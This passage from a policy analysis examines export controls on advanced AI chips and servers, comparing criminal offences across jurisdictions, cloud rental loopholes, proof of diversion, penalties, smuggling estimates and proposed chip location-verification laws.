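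If the reports about Tencent are correct, Datasection will probably have to get a licence or stop serving Tencent at this scale. ServerNews reports that Datasection can end the contracts if American rules change, and that it expected to find new customers easily. The financial risk is still considerable, because in May the company was relying on its existing customer for ¥79.9 billion of its forecast ¥162.2 billion in sales.

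The Bureau reads its October 2023 rule as covering data centres whose main remote user is Chinese, which could also create liability for past deals. That test has no TPP minimum. On this reading, if Tencent used most of the Osaka site, delivering the site's chips in 2025 would have required a licence.

Datasection would have a good defence. The company claims that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips, ServerNews reports. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the export rules allowed such clouds "by design", according to Asianet Newsable. The Bureau's May 2025 policy statement also does not fit easily with its present view. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the statement treated supplying data centres that train models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence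 uses. A company could reasonably conclude from this that ordinary commercial rental did not need a licence.

For the test shipment, suppose the ten servers stay in the Taiwanese data centre named in the buyer's statement, and a Chinese company rents them or a larger number there:

| What the Chinese company rents | Aggregate TPP | American licence? |
|---|---|---|
| The ten servers, in a data centre with hundreds of others | 4.3 million | No |
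| The ten servers, which are the data centre's only ones | 4.3 million | Yes, on the Bureau's reading of the 2023 rule |
| Thirty B300 servers, in the large data centre | 13 million | Yes, under the November rule |
| Thirty B300 servers there, only to recommend products | 13 million | No, if the exporter reports the arrangement |

### The bill that would settle the Bureau's authority

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau clearer authority over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law when the Bureau issued the November rule, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027.

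The Bureau had supported the bill, so its opponents can argue that it would not have asked Congress for power over remote access if it already had that power. The Bureau describes its new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones. That is convincing for a supplier shipping new chips, because American law has long made export licences depend on what the goods will be used for, but less so for a foreign operator whose chips were installed years ago. A court may well treat the two differently.

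### Whether local law covers rental

Renting AI servers to an ordinary Chinese company does not appear to be an offence under the export laws of Taiwan, Japan, Singapore or Malaysia. Offences under these laws require that goods move or, in some cases, that someone provides technology or arranges a sale.

According to 呂, Taiwan's economy ministry said on 2 November that companies in restricted places could get powerful computing by renting cloud services, which creates an enforcement gap. However, the measures it is studying concern exports, and its response to the American rule, as 聯合新聞網 reported it, included no Taiwanese control on rental. Taiwan's promise in the trade agreement to control intangible technology may not cover rental either, because computing power is a service and the customer need not receive any controlled technology.

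ServerNews reports that the parties to the Datasection deal took steps to stay outside certain Japanese laws, including one on foreign exchange. That law may be FEFTA, but FEFTA regulates payments and foreign investment as well as exports, so the report does not show that anyone thought rental was an export.

Singapore's fraud law could cover an operator that lies to a manufacturer about who will have access to the servers, but not one that truthfully names its Chinese customer.

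Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the graphics processors they import, The Vanguard USA reports. Each figure would help to check the other, though neither would identify the customer. For example, Datasection's Sydney site needs about 20 megawatts for 10,000 B300s, so an operator that used as much electricity but declared only 1,000 of them would need to explain the difference.

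### The case for a control, and the objections

A ban on selling chips is meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, but renting gives them the same power. According to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies use overseas data centres especially to train AI models, which Chinese chips cannot yet do. A trained model is a file that the customer can copy to China. If officials later learn that a military contractor has been renting the servers, switching off its access will not recover a model it has already copied.

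Still, rental leaves more control outside China than smuggling does. An operator can record who logs in and end the service, whereas nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled server. If a strict rental rule sends customers back to smugglers, governments will know less about who is using the chips. This is a good reason to license some rental instead of banning all of it, which the Bureau's case-by-case review allows.

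For cloud companies, the rule means investigating who owns their customers, keeping records, and perhaps leaving chips idle during a licence application. Large operators can spread the cost over many contracts, but small ones may refuse customers with complicated ownership, including some with no Chinese connection.

The checks also conflict with customers' privacy. Datasection says confidentiality obligations prevent it from naming its main customer. An operator in that position may have to choose between breaching confidentiality and giving its supplier so little information that the presumption of knowledge applies. A government could reduce this conflict by letting operators identify customers confidentially to an official instead of to a chip supplier. Checking what customers run on the servers is more intrusive than identifying them, because it may expose their data and unreleased products.

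Nvidia objects on commercial grounds, arguing that winning the business of overseas clouds maintains American technological leadership, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Chinese companies that cannot rent Nvidia chips will have more reason to buy Chinese ones, and their orders will help pay for better designs. Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this argument, and its strength depends on how good Chinese chips become. American suppliers should lose few sales to the control as long as Chinese chips are poor substitutes for training and other customers are waiting for Nvidia's. Both conditions could change within a few years.

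A government that wants to punish the supply of remote computing power to customers abroad should regulate the service directly. Its law could require a permit to provide more than a set amount of computing power to specified customers, and make it an offence to knowingly provide it without a permit. The law should specify whether related customers count together and how long the access must last. Prosecutors could then use the operator's contracts and usage records, and would not have to persuade a court that a server had been transferred when it had never moved.

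## Comparing the offences: reach, proof and deterrence

An exporter who sends a B300 server from Japan to a commercial buyer in China without a permit probably faces up to seven years in prison, while a trader who does the same from Singapore probably commits no export offence. The table shows how the law in each jurisdiction treats that sale. A "direct offence" is an export crime that covers the sale, as opposed to fraud, forgery or a false customs declaration.

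| Jurisdiction | AI servers on the list? | Transit and onward shipment | State of mind | Maximum prison term and fine | Direct offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Re-exports and transfers abroad | Wilful for a crime; no such proof for a civil penalty | 20 years; $1 million per violation | Exists |
| Taiwan, present law | Probably not | Transit rule for restricted areas, with no criminal penalty | Intent, including a risk foreseen and accepted | 5 years; NT$3 million | None for servers |
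| Taiwan, ministry's notice | Would be | Indirect routes uncertain | The same | 5 years; NT$3 million | Proposed |
| Taiwan, legislators' bill | Chips yes; servers not named | Indirect routes to the mainland | The same | 10 years; NT$10 million | Proposed |
| Japan | Chips yes; servers probably through their chips | Exports after arrival in Japan, but normally not transit on a through waybill | Intent, including a likely breach accepted | 7 years; ¥20 million (company ¥700 million) or five times the value | Probably exists |
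| South Korea | Chips yes; separate computer code proposed for September 2026 | Transit, transshipment and brokering permits | Probably intent; separate article on negligence | 5 years, or a fine of three times the value | Probably exists |
| Singapore | B300 probably not | Yes for listed goods, with exceptions | Not expressly required for listed goods | 2 years; S$100,000 or three times the value (first offence) | Not found |
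| Hong Kong | B300 probably not | Import and export licences for listed goods | Not established | 7 years; unlimited fine | Not found |
| Malaysia | In a directive, not on the main list | Yes, including transit | Knowledge of, or reason to believe in, a weapons link | 10 years; RM10 million (company RM20 million) | Disputed |
| Thailand, United Arab Emirates | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not found |
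| European Union (German penalties) | Uncertain | Transit only if officials intervene over a weapons or military use | Deliberate for a crime; carelessness for an administrative fine | 5 years or a fine | Only if the EU list covers the B300 |
| United Kingdom | No matching entry found | No general duty found | Deliberate evasion; a lesser offence needs no intent | 10 years; unlimited fine | Not found |

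An offence with a longer maximum sentence does not necessarily have wider coverage. The maximum is seven years in Hong Kong, ten in Britain and five in South Korea, but the South Korean offence is the one that probably covers the test shipment. Doubling the maximum sentence would not affect dealers in AI servers unless the law also listed those servers.

### What the defendant has to know

Suppose a freight forwarder in Taipei books a shipment of ten servers to Tokyo. An email in her inbox gives a Hong Kong warehouse as the delivery address, and she does not ask about it.

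If the offence requires intent, the prosecutor must show that the forwarder meant the servers to go on to China or, in Taiwan and Japan, that she foresaw this and accepted it. The email alone is fairly weak evidence of that. If the offence requires only knowledge, as the American rule on assisting a violation does, her decision not to ask may count against her. Under a "reason to know" test, the email may be enough, because the prosecutor only has to show that a sensible forwarder who had read it would have suspected a diversion.

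Legislators also need to decide which fact the defendant must know. For a commercial sale, Japan's offence is much easier to prove than Malaysia's, even though Japan requires intent and Malaysia only "reason to believe". This is because the Japanese intent concerns only the goods and the missing permit, while Malaysia's test concerns a link to weapons of mass destruction.

It would be sensible to require intent or knowledge for a prison sentence but only "reason to know" for an administrative fine. Exporters who made reasonable inquiries and believed the answers should have a defence against the fine, as they do under Singapore's catch-all control. The forwarder in Taipei would then risk a fine for ignoring the email, and prison only if other messages showed that she understood the plan.

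### Proving where a server went

A false end-user statement is useful evidence if prosecutors can show that it was false when the buyer signed it. In an October 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, of plotting to smuggle servers worth over $300 million to China. They allege that he used false end-user documents and routes through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. One shipment of 27 servers allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur before reaching a buyer based in China. If the named end user never existed or never had room for the equipment, prosecutors could use local records to prove the statement false without evidence from China.

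Serial numbers connect the paperwork to a specific machine. In November 2026, the serial number of a server rack made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte appeared in loan papers for a Shanghai company that had borrowed 96 million yuan against AI equipment, according to 民報's *技嘉GB300捲流向中國疑雲 國科會：配合美國、遵守國際規範*. Gigabyte traced the rack, which holds 72 Nvidia chips, to a Malaysian customer that had received it as a sample in late 2025. The company said it had obtained the required permits and signed an agreement against diversion, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

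The match is strong evidence of who first bought the rack, but weaker evidence that the rack is in Shanghai, because a borrower could list equipment it does not have. It does not show who sent the rack on, by what route or when. The date of the first delivery shows that any later export from Malaysia took place after the country's permit directive of July 2025. The Rakyat Post describes Malaysia as having no specific law against re-exporting chips. That description omits the directive, but it may be right in practice if the directive does not cover commercial sales.

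Delivery checks can help establish when servers went missing. If inspectors record every serial number in September and find half the servers missing in December, investigators have three months of freight records to search. A visit that records only that the room was full of machines is much less useful. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research organisation that tracks AI, quotes a press report about a broker whose $120 million order was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. Nvidia now plans to inspect sites after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

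Smugglers falsify the customs records that should show the next leg of the journey. The servers that Malaysian officers seized in October had been declared as ordinary electronic goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, so a search for the word "server" would have missed them. Investigators might do better to search by weight, value and recipient, since a packed B300 server is much heavier than most boxes of computer parts.

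The records are also in several countries. Singapore said in November that it had received "limited information or assistance" from American authorities in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Malaysia's prime minister said neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request to his country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A law creating a new offence should therefore also let authorities share permit and customs records, including with countries where the same export is not a crime.

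### Fines, confiscation and prison

The maximum fine under Taiwan's present export offence is NT$3 million, or 0.5 per cent of the NT$600 million profit alleged in the Keelung case. The NT$10 million fine proposed in the legislators' bill would be 1.7 per cent. A smuggler who was certain to pay either fine would still keep more than 98 per cent of the profit.

Confiscation has a much larger effect than a fine. If the chance of conviction is 25 per cent, a NT$10 million fine lowers the expected profit by NT$2.5 million, while confiscating the profit lowers it by NT$150 million. But a convicted smuggler who loses only the profit is no worse off than before the crime, so smuggling is still profitable on average unless there is a further loss.

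If an offender who would make a profit *G* has a probability *p* of being convicted, and on conviction loses the profit and pays a fine *F*, the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*. It is zero when *p* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *F*). The following table applies several countries' maximum fines to the 74 servers in the Keelung case, valued at NT$10 million each. It treats the servers as one offence and assumes, for comparison, that each country's law covers them.

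| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of the profit | Chance of conviction at which smuggling stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, present offence | NT$3 million | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Taiwan, legislators' bill | NT$10 million | 1.7% | 98% |
| Malaysia, for a company | About NT$154 million | 26% | 80% |
| Singapore and South Korea, three times the value | NT$2.2 billion | 370% | 21% |
| Japan, five times the value | NT$3.7 billion | 617% | 14% |

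The chance of conviction is unknown. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities have detected about a quarter of diverted computing power, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent. Many detected cases never lead to a conviction, so a smuggler's chance of being convicted is probably lower. Fines based on the value of the goods could deter smugglers at such odds, but only if courts impose fines near the maximum and defendants can pay them.

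Courts could also confiscate the whole sale price instead of only the profit. For the 74 servers, that would be roughly NT$1.34 billion. Even without a fine, smuggling would then stop being profitable at a 45 per cent chance of conviction. Investigators would need to freeze the money early, because a front company may have none left by the time of trial.

Prison matters because a company cannot treat it as a business expense. It is also likely to deter the people a smuggler needs, such as a sales manager or a landlord who lends a server room, because they may receive only a small part of the profit, too little to justify risking five years in prison. It is less likely to deter an organiser who expects to flee abroad.

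Raising the chance of conviction may achieve more than raising the penalty. If the state confiscates the profit, the fine needed to make smuggling unprofitable on average is nine times the profit when the chance of conviction is 10 per cent, but three times when it is 25 per cent. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that three reported cases earned smugglers about $140 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual enforcement budget was $55 million. CNAS proposes a larger budget and rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American securities programme that pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty. The Senate passed a bill for such rewards in May 2026, but it still needed a vote in the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

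At Taiwan's November hearing, Wang Guo-chen, the economist who supported tougher penalties, also said that they must remain proportionate, 呂 reports. A fine based on value meets that concern better than a high fixed minimum, because a person who smuggles one second-hand server would pay much less than the organiser of a NT$600 million scheme.

### Indirect routes and honest resellers

The anti-circumvention clause in Taiwan's bill covers transshipment, resale and any other indirect method. This breadth is useful because smugglers could work out from a list of known methods what was still allowed, and a smuggler who can choose the destination on an air waybill can easily adapt.

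A clause about where goods finally arrive can also apply to people who had no part in the last sale. Suppose a Taiwanese distributor sells ten servers to a real data centre in Kuala Lumpur. Two years later the data centre goes bankrupt, and its liquidator sells the servers to a dealer in Hong Kong. The distributor should not be guilty, and under Taiwan's general rule on intent it would not be, but it could still face a search and a long investigation. 民報 reported that Gigabyte's shares fell by as much as 6.8 per cent on 30 November, although the company said its export had been lawful.

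The American rule of November 2026 shows how broad controls can disrupt trade. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while they worked out how to comply, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*. Bankers also stopped issuing about $500 million in credit to a Singapore cloud company that planned to serve ByteDance. The rule was meant to restrict large deals of that kind, but the halt in shipments also affected buyers with no Chinese customers. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that those affected include research institutes and telecoms companies that want to own their chips.

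The best compromise is a clause that covers every route but makes liability depend on what the seller knew at the time of shipment. The distributor in the example would be safe unless it had already seen the Hong Kong dealer's order. Officials could also publish a list of checks that normally protect a seller, such as visiting the site, recording serial numbers and reporting a customer's request to move the equipment. Completing the checks should not protect a seller who knows the answers are false. In the Keelung case, insiders allegedly helped the buyer pass every check the manufacturers required.

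### How many chips have reached China

CNAS estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model extrapolates from known cases and covers two routes: small resellers that use shell companies, and cloud companies set up as fronts.

Epoch AI estimates the total to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The actual number of chips is lower, about 466,000, because many are faster than an H100.

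Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. First, it started from indictments and press investigations, discounted allegations that may be false, and added an allowance for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so sellers advertise, and journalists can count some of these sellers.

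The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them share inputs. Epoch AI's market calculation uses parts of the CNAS model, and the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents over 2024 and 2025 also starts from CNAS. The case evidence depends heavily on two sets of allegations, about Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, which account for almost 90 per cent of the publicly alleged total. The evidence on Megaspeed is that it imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for anything from none to all of these missing chips having reached China.

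A later report in The Information, an American technology publication, could raise the estimates. It alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India. If true, the report would more than double the number of publicly alleged chips, even after subtracting the 50,000 already in Epoch AI's list.

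Epoch AI's estimate is very uncertain, but even the low end of its range is far above what the known prosecutions in Asia cover. The 74 servers in the Keelung case have the computing power of about 1,350 H100s, or 0.2 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

### Whether enforcement moves the routes

Smugglers can respond to enforcement in one country by shipping through another, but there is little evidence that they have. Malaysia is the best case to examine because its permit rule has a clear start date. Officers were still seizing servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June and October 2026, about a year after the rule took effect, so at least some smuggling still went through Malaysia. It is unclear from the seizures whether the total rose or fell, since more inspections would also lead to more seizures.

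In the Keelung case, the group allegedly shipped by direct flight, then through Indonesia, then through Japan, all within three months. The changes look like evasion, but enforcement against the group did not cause them, because customs officers became suspicious only afterwards. Hendrichs told CNA that most cases reported in the past two years had passed through South-east Asia, though that may partly reflect where journalists and investigators have looked.

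There is better evidence that buyers change how they get computing power. After the United States restricted Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that Chinese companies had been buying legally, smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI treats the restriction as an added incentive to smuggle. Other buyers rent computing power remotely, which Hendrichs, in ABC Color's *El Sudeste Asiático, ¿puerta de entrada a China de chips vetados* (2026), calls the simplest option. But renting was also cheap and mostly legal, so its growth is not clear evidence that customs enforcement worked.

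Grey-market prices in China could help show whether enforcement in Malaysia reduced the total supply of servers or only moved shipments to Thailand. If supply fell, the price of a B300 server in China should rise relative to the price elsewhere; otherwise it should change little. Investigators could compare these prices with monthly trade figures for Malaysia and Thailand, using value per kilogram to find servers declared as something else.

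### Checking where the chips are

A location check could reveal that a chip has been diverted before its serial number appears in a Chinese loan document. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

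Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. A slower response proves little, because the network may be congested. The test is harder to apply in Taiwan because Taipei is less than 200 kilometres from the mainland, so a response would have to arrive in about one millisecond to show that the chip is not on the mainland.

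The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In early December congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, unnamed sources told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

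Under the version Eastland describes, the Commerce Department would require exported AI chips to have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted site audits and company certifications as well as signals. Another earlier text from the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the department up to a year to require checks before an export, re-export or in-country transfer, so servers that were never moved again could escape the requirement.

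Nvidia's trade association objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found that signal-based checks were the cheapest available method.

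Nvidia itself has since weakened the objection. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software runs on the customer's servers and sends data to a service that Nvidia manages. It is not a tracker built into the chip and cannot switch the chip off, according to 世界新聞網's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B300s, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's figures.

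Nvidia also argued in October that the diversion found so far was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already had. The estimates above make that hard to accept. According to a congressman quoted by the financial news site 鉅亨網, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under oath in December that some chips had been diverted to China.

The company's stronger objection is to remote shutdown. It argued that "kill switches and backdoors" would give hackers a way into the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A location check does not need a shutdown function, so this objection is not a good argument against the Chip Security Act as described. Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argue that location checks would help exporters, because officials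 could approve more sales if they could see where the chips went.

Prosecutors could use a location record to show that the ten servers left the Taiwanese data centre between two dates. This would help to prove an unlicensed export under Japanese law once the servers moved on from Tokyo, but the flight from Taiwan would still not be a crime under Taiwan's present law. The defence could challenge the record's accuracy, so prosecutors would need someone who could explain in court how the location check works.

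A smuggler can evade a location check by disconnecting the server or removing the software, but a server can also miss a check for innocent reasons, such as a repair or a power failure. Legislators could require the owner to report the server's location within, say, seven days of a missed check and to make the server available for inspection. Failure to do so would be an administrative violation that officials could prove without evidence from China. In the test shipment, this requirement could expose the buyer before the servers left Taiwan.

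Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before going online. That could make a smuggled server useless to its buyer, which no criminal penalty can do. It would also raise Nvidia's security objection again, since a fault in the licensing system or an attack on it could shut down a lawful data centre.
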